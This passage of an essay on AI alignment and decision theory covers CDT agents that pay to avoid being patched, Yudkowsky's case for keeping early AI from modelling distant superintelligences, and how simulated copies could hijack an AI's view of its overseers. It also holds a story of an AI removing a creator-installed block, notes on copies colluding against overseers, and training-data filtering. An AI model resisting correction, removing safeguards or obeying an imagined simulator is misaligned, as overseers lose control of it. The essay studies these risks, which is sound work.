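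Soares and Fallenstein get the same split with copies. A CDT agent knows that it will be copied and will then play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy. Mutual cooperation again gives each player 2, and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Before the copying, the agent rewrites itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and the agent will get 2 instead of 1. If it can rewrite itself only after the copying, it treats the copy's choice as independent of its own. If the copy cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 2*p* + 1, so neither the agent nor the copy rewrites itself, and each gets 1. The agent has the same goals at both times, but its method for comparing actions gives different answers.

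In a variant of their computer-virus blackmail, the agent resists repair. After the researcher steals its original source code, but before the researcher decides whether to plant the virus, the agent can bind itself never to pay. An agent that would do this is better off, because the researcher could foresee the refusal from the original code and would not plant the virus. But a CDT agent treats the researcher's prediction as outside its control. If it is sure that the prediction is "will pay", it expects the virus whatever it does, and binding itself would only turn a loss of $100 million into one of $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might pay $49 million to avoid being bound.

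The cut-off also limits acausal cooperation. According to Arbital, the rewritten agent acts as if it controls only correlated events causally downstream of its creation. A mind with no causal contact with us is never downstream of anything we build, so the agent would never cooperate with it on the grounds that the two reason alike, however long the agent or its successors reflected. The agent loses nothing if this kind of cooperation is worthless, but by default it gives up a great deal if the cooperation is very valuable.

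These examples show that a wrong theory can survive self-improvement, but not that it would do so in a real AI system. Soares and Fallenstein call a perfect CDT agent impractical, since it would have to know everything about the world and evaluate every possible action. A trained system probably follows no theory that strictly, and might argue itself out of CDT as some people have. Defenders of two-boxing, such as the philosopher who describes refereeing Yudkowsky and Soares's paper in *On Functional Decision Theory*, would also deny that the surviving behaviour is a flaw. Switching to EDT wouldn't easily solve the problem, because Soares and Fallenstein find that EDT agents are unstable under self-modification for similar reasons.

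### Whose theory an approval-directed agent follows

Oesterheld asked which decision theory Christiano's approval-directed agent would follow. The candidates are the theory the overseer uses to estimate how good an action is in expectation and the theory the agent uses to work out which action will get the highest rating.

In his model, the agent takes an action *a*, and the overseer may then make an observation *o*. The reward R is the overseer's estimate of U(H), the value of the whole history of the world. Ignoring any private information the overseer has, an evidential overseer calculates E[U(H) | a, o], and a causal overseer calculates E[U(H) | do(a), o], where do(a) means setting the action from outside, so that it gives no evidence about its own causes. The agent picks the action with the highest E[R | a] if it follows EDT, or the highest E[R | do(a)] if it follows CDT.

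The answer depends on what the overseer sees. Take Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 90% of the time, and suppose the overseer eventually sees how much money the agent made. The choice of boxes then adds nothing to the overseer's estimate:

E[U(H) | a, o] = E[U(H) | do(a), o] = E[U(H) | o]

Both kinds of overseer give the same reward, which depends only on the money, so the agent faces the original problem. If it follows CDT, it takes both boxes, even if its overseer believes in taking only one.

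If the payoff stays hidden, the overseer sees only the choice. An evidential overseer rates one box at $900,000 and both boxes at $101,000. The agent's choice causes this rating, so E[R | a] = E[R | do(a)], and CDT and EDT agents both take one box. A causal overseer rates both boxes $1,000 above one box, so either kind of agent takes both.

| Agent | Overseer | Overseer sees the payoff | Overseer sees only the choice |
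|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| CDT | EDT | Both boxes | One box |
| EDT | CDT | One box | Both boxes |
| EDT | EDT | One box | One box |

An agent acts on its own decision theory when its overseer judges it by results, but on the overseer's when the overseer judges only the action. Oesterheld proves this for a single decision, assuming that the agent already has a model of the world and that the overseer knows at least as much as the agent. His proof leaves out links between copies of an agent, which ordinary causal diagrams cannot represent, but he expects the conclusion to hold with them included. Real overseers may learn from both the action and its results, in which case designers have to align both decision theories.

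Suppose an overseer who accepts causal decision theory sees only the agent's choice in Newcomb's problem. If the agent takes both boxes, she expects that it probably got only $1,000. If she rates actions by how much she expects the agent won, she rewards it for taking one box. To reward taking both boxes, which she considers rational, she has to give ratings that she knows are poor estimates of what the agent won.

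This narrows the claim that approval-direction commits its designers to nothing. In Christiano's own version, the overseer sees only the action, and Oesterheld reports that Christiano considers this crucial. The designers in that version don't have to choose a decision theory, but the overseer's ratings express one, and the agent acts on it until the overseer's view changes. Christiano would accept this because a person's view can change, unlike a fixed formula.

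If results affect the ratings, the agent also acts on a theory that perhaps nobody chose. This could easily happen by accident, because developers often reward AI systems for results, such as finishing a task or passing a test. Even the overseer that Christiano imagines has the benefit of hindsight, and if that includes seeing how much was in the boxes, the agent follows its own theory instead of the overseer's. Oesterheld advises anyone who wants the overseer's theory to govern to have the overseer give each reward before making new observations. This makes the ratings less accurate and may slow learning. He leaves open which theory, if any, describes current reinforcement learning systems.

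### Whether correction from outside is enough

Christiano replies to the whole argument about self-repair that a corrigible agent changes its decision theory because its overseers ask it to, whether or not its current theory supports the change. As he describes the disagreement, Yudkowsky imagines an agent that uses the right theory in the long run because it started with the right one, while he imagines an agent that gets there by deferring to people and may use a wrong theory in the meantime. Christiano thought nobody had given a strong answer to this reply.

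The reply works well for the CDT agent, because overseers can replace its theory completely, including the cut-off. If the new theory takes account of predictions that other people made from the old code, the agent will refuse to pay even a blackmailer who stole that code. The agent could not have achieved this by rewriting itself. A blackmailer who foresees the correction has no reason to plant the virus.

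But the agent's willingness to accept correction must not depend on a CDT calculation. An agent that accepts correction only because this usually has good effects will make an exception for the patch it would pay $49 million to avoid. Similarly, Soares and Fallenstein saw that an agent unsure of its values may learn them from people and still resist changes to the framework in which it represents its uncertainty. They had no formal account of corrigibility that solved this. Correction can also come too late. If a predictor left box B empty because it expected nobody to correct the agent, an agent that has since learned to take only box B gets nothing.

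An approval-directed agent is simple to correct if its overseer sees only its actions, because the agent's choices change when the overseer starts rating actions differently. If the overseer judges by results, somebody first has to notice that the agent is following a different theory. An overseer who favours one-boxing might notice that the agent keeps taking both boxes and wins only $1,000 nine times out of ten. Asking the agent to change may not be enough. It will accept the change if the overseer rates the act of accepting. But if the overseer waits to see how much money the change brings in, the agent evaluates the change by its own theory, and a CDT agent will want to keep taking both boxes whenever the predictor examined it before the change.

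Christiano's reply therefore covers both cases if overseers directly reward the agent for accepting correction and know which correction to ask for. MIRI's argument still partly holds because of the second condition. Overseers with a mistaken theory will not ask for a better one, and the agent will act on their mistake. They could ask the system to work out which theory they would choose after more thought. But Soares and Fallenstein point out that people would first have to trust the system to make that decision well, and they doubt that current decision theory is good enough even for this.

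Christiano replied that people might handle such problems about as badly without AI, so researchers should consider them separately from alignment. This is reasonable for mistakes that people and AI systems would make equally often, but less convincing for Newcomb-like problems, because an AI system is far easier to copy and inspect than a person. A mistaken view that does a person almost no harm could do serious harm in a system that faces accurate predictors every day. Designers could reduce this risk if they found a reliable way to keep early systems from thinking about the strangest of these cases.

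## The case for keeping early AI systems from thinking about distant superintelligences

In Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences*, Yudkowsky argues that people can put off questions about acausal threats and simulations, but only if early AI systems avoid them too. Unless people are extremely confident that an AI system is robust and shares their values, he says, they should not want it to model alien civilisations that might contain superintelligences or run simulations. His proposal covers every AI short of a "Sovereign", his term for one that acts in the world on its own judgement. He knows of no task that would require a more limited system to think about distant superintelligences, so he suggests designing the first AI so that it "just does not think about aliens, period".

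Keeping early AI systems from thinking about distant superintelligences would require less of people than MIRI's older programme, since nobody would have to solve decision theory first. It would require more than Christiano does, because the system would have to be deliberately kept from thinking about this subject as well as being competent and corrigible.

### The four harms

Yudkowsky lists four things that could go wrong. An AI trying to predict an alien superintelligence might model it in so much detail that the model became a hostile superintelligence itself and escaped. The AI might become convinced that it was probably in a simulation, and that the simulator chose what caused its experiences. It might give in to blackmail. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI models a mind whose only goal is to make paperclips, and concludes that this mind will do something terrible unless the AI rewrites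 its own goals to fill the universe with paperclips and hides the change from its programmers. Modelling an alien civilisation could also create beings inside the computer that can suffer, which Yudkowsky calls mindcrime.

Mindcrime would be a harm even if every argument about acausal influence were wrong. But it would probably take enormous computing power, and so would simulating a superintelligence that could escape. Blackmail and coerced beliefs may need only a rough idea of the distant mind and an argument that the AI finds convincing, so these dangers are more likely before a handoff.

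Christiano replied that a simulated superintelligence breaking out would matter only if AI development on Earth was so slow that speculating about aliens had become the best route to powerful AI, and that going so slowly was a dead end for other reasons. He also expected any system with that much computing power to think about how to think, and so to need a realistic view of its own robustness, which designers have to get right anyway. Yudkowsky answered that he had in mind an AI whose preferences stop it from using most of its abilities. A smaller, hostile mind inside it, without that restraint, could be more dangerous than the AI itself.

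Christiano also worried that if safety researchers keep raising concerns that sound crazy and turn out to be crazy, nobody will listen to real concerns that also sound crazy. Yudkowsky agreed that this topic would not be high on his list of concerns to raise with a sceptical audience.

### How simulated copies could redirect an AI

The attack on an AI's beliefs about its environment has received the most attention. In *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, Yudkowsky explains that it threatens any AI whose goals refer to the causes of its inputs. For example, an AI that tries to do what its programmers really want has to work out who is producing the keystrokes it receives and what they want.

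Suppose such an AI runs in a laboratory on Earth, and a distant superintelligence runs a million copies of it with the same memories and the same inputs. In the copies' worlds, the superintelligence produces the keystrokes. The AI cannot tell which one it is. Elga's rule treats all the candidates as equally likely, so an AI that follows it puts its chance of being the one on Earth at 1 in 1,000,001. It concludes that the "programmers" it should obey are almost certainly the superintelligence, and does what the superintelligence wants. The AI in the laboratory reasons exactly as the copies do, so it acts the same way, and its actions affect people on Earth. Christiano's example of the stolen password is a special case, in which the copies distort the ratings that an AI predicts.

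The AI does the damage itself by modelling a superintelligence that would run the copies. The superintelligence never sends anything to Earth. If it follows a logical decision theory, it has a reason to run the copies, because it regards its own choice as linked to the AI's model of that choice. It also stands to gain a great deal. Suppose running the copies takes a billionth of the resources it would gain by controlling everything that Earth's AI will ever reach. Even with a one-in-a-million chance of success, its expected gain would be a thousand times the resources it used.

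The superintelligence would prefer to save resources by making the AI expect copies without actually running them. According to one reply in the discussion on Arbital, an AI that could predict the superintelligence well enough would not be fooled, so the superintelligence would run real copies, which would take very little of its resources. The AI's belief that it was probably a copy might then be correct, and a safeguard that only removes false beliefs would not help. This is a good reason to want the AI never to consider the matter.

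Yudkowsky expects the attack to succeed by default if three conditions hold, and each could hold well before a handoff:

1. The AI reasons about what causes its inputs, and counts itself as part of the world it is modelling. A system that asks whether a message came from its user or an intruder has already begun to do this. If its developers run it in many copies, it also has ordinary reasons to wonder which copy it is.
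2. The AI thinks that distant superintelligences probably follow logical decision theories and care what happens in our part of the universe. It does not have to be anywhere near superintelligent to think so, and it could pick up both ideas by reading.
3. Somebody who changes the AI's beliefs about its environment can change what it tries to do. This is true to some degree of any corrigible system that has to identify its overseers before accepting correction from them. The property that is supposed to make deferral safe therefore also gives an attacker a target.

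Even then, the likelihood of the attack is unclear. The AI would have to accept something like the indifference rule, which Weatherson rejects, and it would need a reason to expect one simulator's copies to outnumber those of rivals who want something else.

Keeping an AI from thinking about distant superintelligences would remove the second condition, because the AI would have no views about them. Yudkowsky also recommends caution about designs in which a belief about the environment is enough to cause a catastrophe, without any check that depends on the AI's direct inputs. One such check would be a shutdown signal that works regardless of who the AI thinks sent it, since people on Earth can press the real button. He hoped for alarms that would sound when an AI began to imagine distant superintelligences planning to hack it.

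### Rolf Nelson's earlier proposal

The idea of using simulations to influence an AI began as a defence against a rogue AI. Yudkowsky credits Christiano with noticing the security problem this idea poses, and Rolf Nelson with an earlier, less general suggestion. Christiano declined the credit because he thought several people had seen the problem before he wrote about it. Nelson developed his suggestion in 2007 on a blog whose posts include *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007). He imagined a rogue AI that people could no longer control. People could announce in advance that if they ever built a friendly AI, it would run copies of the rogue, reward those that treated humanity well and shut down the rest. The rogue could not rule out being one of the copies.

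Nelson assigns the rogue a reward of 1 for taking over with no regard for people, and 0.999 for taking over but leaving them reasonable autonomy. Let *p* be the probability the rogue assigns to being a simulated copy that will get nothing for the ruthless takeover. That takeover is worth 1 − *p*, so the rogue spares people once *p* is above 0.001. A simulator can therefore influence an agent that is 99% sure it is real, as long as complying would lose the agent little reward. A hostile superintelligence that wanted a small favour would need far fewer than a million copies.

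Nelson also listed ways the plan could fail. The rogue might reason its way to rejecting the simulation hypothesis, its creators might have given it an axiom that its world is not a simulation, or it might have a goal of never letting anyone manipulate it with rewards and punishments. These are also possible safeguards for an AI against a distant superintelligence. Nelson called the axiom irrational in one sense, since AIs in that situation would on average achieve more of their goals if they accepted that they might be simulated. But people who build an AI care mainly about what the real one does, so they might willingly accept that loss. The axiom is also less drastic than exclusion, because the AI could still think about aliens. However, it would not protect the AI from a blackmailer who threatened to do something terrible outside any simulation.

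### What exclusion would require

Yudkowsky's *Epistemic exclusion* defines an exclusion as a limit that keeps an AI from modelling some part of reality, or allows it only a restricted kind of model. An AI that can examine and change itself must also not want to remove the limit. Yudkowsky said in 2015 that nobody had investigated how to achieve this.

This is difficult because most facts are connected to many others. Yudkowsky asks how anyone could build an AI that was very good at predicting everything except what is in your basement. To predict the rest of the world well, the AI would probably construct something that was not technically a model of the basement but served the same purpose. Similarly, a mathematician who must never find out whether 333 is prime would have to avoid the simple rule that a number is divisible by nine if its digits add up to a multiple of nine. Even then, somebody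 could ask the mathematician to multiply 3 by 100 + 10 + 1, which gives 333.

Ordinary questions lead an AI to think about distant superintelligences just as easily. Suppose somebody asks it why astronomers see no sign of aliens (the Fermi paradox). To answer well, it has to consider how long civilisations last, what they build and whether anyone could see it from here, so it soon starts thinking about alien AI. Yudkowsky recognised that a sufficiently advanced AI would naturally think about this, and that its designers would have to counteract the tendency. They would have the same trouble with Bostrom's simulation argument and with most recent work on decision theory.

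Yudkowsky thought the exclusion did not have to be perfect, because its purpose was practical and a partial one might be enough. An AI could know that aliens may exist, for example, without working out what a particular superintelligence would threaten to do. But if blackmail and the environment attack need only a rough model of the distant mind, even a small gap in the exclusion could matter.

Exclusion also makes deferral harder. Somebody has to answer the acausal questions eventually, and an AI that cannot think about distant minds cannot help. People would have to use such systems to build a later one that they trusted with the questions, and then decide when to lift the exclusion without advice from any system that understood the danger.

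Another possible drawback is that we may have obligations to distant minds. In *AI creation and the cosmic host*, Bostrom argues that human civilisation most likely exists within a "cosmic host", meaning the beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. These could be galactic civilisations, simulators or gods. He suggests that humility towards them may be more appropriate than following our own convictions regardless. An AI kept from thinking about distant superintelligences could not find out what the host's norms were.

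*What can we say about the cosmic host* breaks Bostrom's argument into five assumptions: that rationality is a useful guide to alien minds, that some civilisations can coordinate on a vast scale, that they have stable preferences about the cosmos, that those preferences give us moral or prudential reasons to act, and that a superintelligent AI can discover those preferences. If each assumption had a 70% chance of being true given the earlier ones, all five would hold about 17% of the time. That chance is high enough to count against permanently keeping AI systems from thinking about distant superintelligences. It matters less for a temporary restriction, unless the host cares how the first limited systems behave.

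### Whether a capable system would keep the block

An AI might also remove the exclusion for what it considers good reasons. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* makes this case with a story about a superintelligence that has a single limited task and wants to leave humanity unharmed. The AI reads Vernor Vinge's *True Names*, in which hackers hunt a bandit whose delayed replies suggest the signals may come from beyond Earth. It realises it is in a similar position. The people it works for are very unlike it, so it has to check that they are what they seem to be.

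While thinking this over, the AI notices an odd block whenever it tries to relate distant superintelligences to its values. Its creators appear to have put the block there to protect it. But alien superintelligences that had already hacked the AI and were posing as humanity would want the same block. Because the AI cares about the real humanity, it feels obliged to remove the block and find out whether this has happened. It then designs its own defences against such manipulation, and the work of building the block has achieved nothing.

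The essay concedes that this is only one scenario and that there are obvious objections to generalising from it. One is that the AI in the story can already imagine superintelligences posing as humanity, which a thorough exclusion would have prevented, though Yudkowsky's basement example suggests how hard a thorough exclusion would be. Another is that a corrigible system would report the block to its overseers instead of removing it. This helps only if the system believes that they really are its overseers, which the AI in the story has begun to doubt. The story is most convincing for a system that can redesign itself. An early system of roughly human ability might notice the block and be unable to do anything about it.

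The author would prefer to make the AI resistant to manipulation by distant minds, by aligning its "logical immune system", but has no idea how to do this. Nobody yet knows how to keep an AI from thinking about distant superintelligences either.

Christiano objected on Arbital that, to the extent that people can imagine these scenarios, it seems "pretty futile" to try to stop sophisticated AI systems from considering them. He was much more optimistic about straightforward ways of preventing the harm, which might include correcting an AI's mistakes about simulations while there are still few of them.

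### Removing the topic from language models

Christiano's remark looks stronger now than when he made it. Developers train language models on much of the public web, which almost certainly includes the Arbital pages and Nelson's blog. *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, an exploratory set of tests from 2026, shows that models can also work with such ideas. The experimenter gave them 30 stories about possible futures and asked them whether to put human welfare, the reduction of suffering or the norms of the cosmic host first. Gemini 3 Pro chose the cosmic norms 18% of the time. This rose to 35% after it read principles that put a 90% probability on the host's existence, and to about 43% after it read a different set that left out aliens and simulations but kept the updateless style of reasoning.

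Most of these results come from only three runs, and Claude Opus 4.6's results hardly changed. The second set of principles also lacked the first set's strict priority on preventing suffering, and many of the stories had cosmic settings of their own. Still, the tests suggest that deleting all the talk of aliens from an AI's instructions might not remove the relevant reasoning. In a separate conversation about Bostrom's paper, a Gemini model described a "False God Exploit", an attack that becomes possible if an AI defers to cosmic powers. This resembles the danger that Yudkowsky wanted early systems never to think about.

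Developers could instead try to keep the topic out of a model's training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with biology topics that stood in for knowledge about weapons. Their stronger filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set. The 6.9-billion-parameter models they then trained lacked the filtered knowledge and seemed no worse at anything else. The models also substantially resisted relearning it when trained on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text on those topics. But they could still use the information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool.

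A filter that removes whole documents can miss a lot. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found evidence that models learn abilities from short passages inside otherwise harmless documents. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make a model bad at medicine. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. Their largest model, with about a billion parameters, then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model at predicting such text, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is about 20 times as much, but only around 0.01% of the text used in its original training. The model also got somewhat worse at biology, which is a mild version of the basement problem.

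These methods should work better on bodies of fact than on a line of argument. Medicine is full of facts that a model could not work out for itself, but the environment attack follows in a few steps from ideas about copies, simulations and self-interest, all of which have other uses. Language models can also fill in gaps. In one experiment from *Connecting the Dots* (2024), a model trained only on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities worked out that the city was Paris. A capable system might reconstruct the attack in a similar way, or a user could paste in a web page that explains it. To make reconstruction unlikely, developers would have to remove a good deal of philosophy, game theory and science fiction, which would make the model less useful for the philosophical work that people want to defer to it.

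A more modest plan would let early systems know the argument but train them not to pursue it in their ordinary work. Yudkowsky's alarm is also more practical for language models than for the designs he had in mind, because language models do much of their reasoning in words that a monitor can read. But this plan gives up the main protection of exclusion, since a model that knows the argument could still come to accept it, and the monitor could fail to notice.

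## The case for settling initial philosophical attitudes before a handoff

A fourth view of deferral is that people can leave most of the philosophical work to later AI systems, but should think about those systems' initial attitudes before the handoff. Someone will eventually have to let an AI system think about distant minds, and that system will already have attitudes about what counts as a good reason, how confident to be about things nobody can observe, and when to stop thinking and act.

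In *Clarifying 'wisdom'*, DiGiovanni (2025) starts from the sensible-sounding policy of making sure AI systems get wiser before they do anything irreversible in unfamiliar territory. He suggests that being wiser partly means having a clearer idea of what would make a decision a catastrophic mistake. He calls an idea a "wisdom concept" if our views about it affect which decisions we would call catastrophic mistakes, and if nobody has a clear objective test of which views are more correct.

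The strength of a bridge meets neither condition, because everyone agrees that a collapse is a disaster and engineers can test the bridge. In Counterfactual Mugging, by contrast, an agent that pays Omega after tails loses $100. Someone who favours updateless choice thinks the agent followed a good policy, while someone who favours CDT thinks it threw money away. Both expected the loss, so seeing it happen doesn't change either person's mind.

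### Two copies of AlignedBot

DiGiovanni illustrates the problem with a short dialogue, which he admits is a caricature. AlignedBot is as capable as possible at every task with objective feedback, and it has already made civilisation secure. Two copies of it discuss acausal trade. One wants to do whatever is best for the values they serve, using the most reasonable decision theory and probabilities. The other asks what exactly that means. They consider asking more copies of themselves to reflect on it, but the humans left that reflection to them in the first place.

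The second copy asks how likely it is that distant superintelligences who love pointy shapes make decisions the way AlignedBot does, and the first answers 0.213. It defends the principles behind this number by pointing to its record of accurate forecasts. The second asks why a good record on other questions is a reason to trust those principles on this one. They finally decide to look up their developers' views from 2030 and idealise them, but they get stuck on what "idealise" means.

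What such a system does can depend on a numerical estimate like 0.213. In the model of a million agents described earlier, an agent should share only if it estimates its influence over each agent with different values at more than about 0.0007. Two systems with estimates on either side of that threshold will act differently, and neither will ever find out whether it was right.

DiGiovanni's argument has four premises:

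1. Aligned AI systems will make some decisions that nobody can reverse, and whether those decisions are mistakes depends on wisdom concepts.
2. The first systems that people defer to will have some initial attitudes towards these concepts, and those attitudes will shape what their successors decide.
3. Further thought will not necessarily bring those attitudes into line with the ones people would endorse on reflection.
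4. People cannot tell that a system has good attitudes from the fact that it is capable in areas they can check and has not disempowered them.

If all four are true, leaving all the thinking to AI systems could be a case of "garbage in, garbage out", even if the decisions aren't urgent. AlignedBot could wait a million years before trading with anyone and still spend that time reasoning from the wrong initial attitudes.

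One objection to the fourth premise is that a truly aligned system has the right attitudes by definition. DiGiovanni accepts that this may be true, but developers cannot observe whether a system is aligned in that sense.

The third premise is easier to doubt. The blogger Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham’s Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), points out that people know plenty of things nobody can verify, such as that stars go on existing after they have receded out of sight. Evolution selected us for reproduction and gave us some philosophical ability along the way, so AI systems that people deliberately train for philosophy should do better. He puts the odds that the world could in principle build systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions at about 60%. But he grants that reflection might only make a system's beliefs more consistent, in which case a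 system with wrong starting points could stay wrong. (Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research hopes for a "basin of good deference", in which systems that start out good enough keep improving their successors.)

Adelstein's favourite plan comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent systems with different "epistemic constitutions", such as different weights on intuition and simplicity. They would see which system did best on questions with checkable answers, and trust it on the rest. This is a more careful version of AlignedBot's appeal to its forecasting record, and the same objection applies. Two systems could do equally well at physics and still give different answers to Newcomb's problem. Adelstein himself says the right ways of reasoning might differ between checkable questions and the rest.

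People could instead defer to a large population of simulated humans. DiGiovanni thinks this might be better, but accidents could determine which humans are chosen, since there is no objective test of who is philosophically wise. Competition could also spread philosophical views for reasons unrelated to their merit.

### Decision theory, anthropics and metaphilosophy

DiGiovanni lists eight groups of wisdom concepts. Decision theory is the most familiar, but choosing between CDT, EDT and updatelessness still leaves some questions open. Suppose two AI systems both accept EDT and are considering whether to cooperate with similar agents across a large universe. One interprets deciding to cooperate as committing to help whoever makes the same commitment, while the other interprets it as choosing the cooperative act in the case at hand. They may therefore treat their choices as evidence about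 different groups of agents, and disagree about whether cooperation is worthwhile.

DiGiovanni also questions the hope that mature superintelligences will converge on one decision theory and then coordinate because they reason alike. A decision theory defines what makes a decision good, but an agent with limited computing power also needs a procedure for making decisions. Agents who accept the same theory may use different procedures, which could make one agent's choice weaker evidence about another's.

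Treutlein thinks AI systems' views on decision theory matter more if the gains from evidential cooperation are vast, but adds that promoting such cooperation could make other risks from advanced AI worse. For example, copies of a misaligned system might cooperate with one another against their overseers. Developers therefore can't avoid risk just by training systems to favour cooperation.

Anthropics is the study of what to conclude from the fact that you exist and observe what you do. In a standard puzzle called Sleeping Beauty, researchers put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads, or twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads? "Halfers" answer 1/2, because the coin was fair and she has learned nothing new about it. "Thirders" answer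 1/3. In 1,000 runs of the experiment, the coin would land heads about 500 times, and about 500 of the 1,500 wakings would follow heads. Both sides agree on these numbers but disagree about whether she should count tosses or wakings. Adelstein says he knows that thirders are right, which many philosophers would dispute.

The same disagreement affects beliefs about the universe. Suppose an AI system, before taking its own existence into account, considers a universe with a thousand civilisations like ours as likely as one with a million. If it reasons as thirders do, it becomes about 99.9% sure that it lives in the larger one, whereas it can stay at 50% if it reasons as halfers do. DiGiovanni credits the researcher Emery Cooper with observing that anthropics heavily affects which value systems an agent should cooperate with. Such beliefs also affect how much the agent can expect to gain from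 cooperating. In one of Treutlein's models with two value systems, the gains from trade are roughly proportional to the square of the probability an agent assigns to others holding the other values, so halving that probability cuts the expected gain to about a quarter.

The subject is hard to avoid. Bostrom has argued that ordinary science needs some assumption about which observer one is likely to be. His reason is that in a large enough universe, faulty instruments give every possible reading to some observer somewhere, so the fact that somebody got a particular reading rules out almost nothing.

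AI systems could also start with different attitudes to metaphilosophy. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Wei Dai describes philosophy as what people do when they have a confusing question and no established method for answering it. In an example from DiGiovanni, an AI system tries to stay open-minded by committing to do whatever a maximally wise version of its present self would have wanted, but it defines "maximally wise" using its present ideas about probability. It later rejects Bayesianism, the view that rational beliefs are probabilities that an agent revises by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. Its commitment still binds it to what an ideal Bayesian would have wanted, so it has accidentally locked in a theory of knowledge. A proposal called open-minded updatelessness might leave room for such changes of view, though it is not obvious how to specify it well.

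Staying uncertain doesn't solve the problem either. A system that is unsure which of two accounts of rational belief is right needs some way to weigh them, and using either account to do so would beg the question.

DiGiovanni leaves open how much of this work people should do before a handoff, and he does not ask them to finish it. He asks what minimal specification of our philosophical standards would be good enough to lock in. Perhaps the first systems only need to recognise these questions as open and avoid definitions that implicitly settle them. Choosing their attitudes in more detail carries a risk. In a 2026 podcast for Forethought, a research organisation, Adelstein and the interviewer Fin Moorhouse discussed how selecting against moral conclusions that people find weird could lock in something mediocre. Developers who trained away every odd opinion about anthropics might do the same,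 since all the known theories have odd consequences.

### Dai's argument from philosophical difficulty

Dai (2019) makes a broader case, which also covers ethics, in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. He argues that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right. At first he could think of only three ways for AI to go well in this respect. People could solve the important problems and program in the answers, understand philosophical reasoning well enough to program that in, or have AI systems learn philosophical reasoning from humans.

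Others later suggested two more ways, which made him slightly more optimistic. Everyone could agree to stop technological progress after developing AI but before colonising space, and spend thousands or millions of years on the philosophical questions. Or AI systems could be corrigible to their users, keep the users who care about philosophy safe, and get them a fair share of the universe until they had answered the questions.

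The plan that relies on corrigible systems is close to Christiano's version of deferral. Dai thinks a lot has to go right: enough users have to care about philosophy, their ignorance must not cause a disaster in the meantime, and their judgement has to stay sound. In a fast-moving world, a corrigible system might have to ask its user about many things, and the questions themselves could corrupt the user's values. If the systems answered to AI companies instead, the companies would have tremendous power, which could corrupt them too.

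The alignment researcher Rohin Shah was most optimistic about this plan. He thought several of these dangers would exist without AI, and that an overseer who wanted to solve metaphilosophy would find it easier with a corrigible system's help. Dai answered that solving metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so if people have made little progress on it by the time AI reaches human level, AI probably won't be able to help much. Shah saw no argument for this, and said his view depended on whether corrigible AI can help with hard philosophy.

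Shah suspected that AI might narrow the gap between technology and philosophy. He thought humans are only just capable of philosophy, so there may be more room for improvement there, but he called these intuitions "extremely fragile and probably wrong". Dai expected the gap to widen, partly because there may be more market demand for technical ability than for philosophical ability.

Another commenter, William_S, asked whether a pretty good future might need much less philosophy than the best possible one. Dai granted a significant chance of this. For example, influencing larger universes might turn out to be impossible or not worthwhile, and then people would lose nothing by never solving that problem. But he didn't want to rely on it. William_S came to agree that the argument was a reason to put more effort into philosophy, but not that people are doomed without a lot of progress. His view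 seems right for acausal trade, where a mistake mostly means missing out on gains, but it understates the risk of extortion, where people could lose what they already have.

### Why Dai wants to slow AI development

Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, argues that company leaders and policymakers are unlikely to deploy an AI system while legible problems remain open, because they understand those problems. Illegible problems are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may well deploy without a solution to them. Acausal trade is an extreme example of an illegible problem.

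Suppose leaders will deploy a powerful system once researchers have solved the legible problems, meaning the ones the leaders understand. If those take ten years and the illegible problems take fifteen, the system arrives five years too early. If researchers solve the legible problems in five years instead, it arrives ten years too early. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value, and that making an illegible problem highly legible is almost as good as solving it. If he is right, working on alignment first and philosophy later brings the handoff forward and leaves less time for any question that must be settled before it. According to Dai's paraphrase, Christiano answers that researchers sometimes have to solve a legible problem to gain the skills for a less legible one.

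A commenter doubted that leaders would hold back even for problems they understood. For example, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Dai replied to a similar objection that his argument still applies to whichever problems are likely to hold up deployment. His reply defends the point about speeding up deployment, but the objection is a bigger problem for his remedy, because if leaders ignore dangers they understand, explaining acausal trade to them will not delay deployment.

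Dai's first choice is to pause or stop AI development. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he says that defending people against AI-powered persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, which could take at least several decades, judging from comparable fields such as metaethics. So he thinks people probably cannot reduce all the major risks to an acceptable level without a long pause. He also argues that stopping is the least radical change, so its effects are the easiest to predict.

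Making AI systems better at philosophy is only part of his plan B. In the comments on *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), he agrees that this improvement might make them more capable in general, and adds that it might not be feasible in time. It is also much easier to make a system look good at philosophy than to make it good, and people might then trust it too much.

It is less clear when such a pause could end. Dai has written that these problems seem to require a breakthrough in metaphilosophy so convincing that everyone ends up agreeing with it. Philosophers rarely agree that widely, so a pause that waited for such a breakthrough might never end. DiGiovanni is looking for a specification that is good enough to start from, which looks like a more usable standard if anyone can say what counts as good enough.

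In Dai's 2026 interview with Forethought, he and Moorhouse also discussed whether people need to solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AI systems with crucial questions about the long-run future, and whether those systems' wisdom will inevitably lag behind their abilities in coding, maths and science. They asked whether a good future needs philosophical agreement, or whether well-designed institutions would be enough. Institutions can let people go on disagreeing about ethics, but they help less if one group can make a binding commitment to distant agents at everyone else's expense.

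### Assistants without philosophical views

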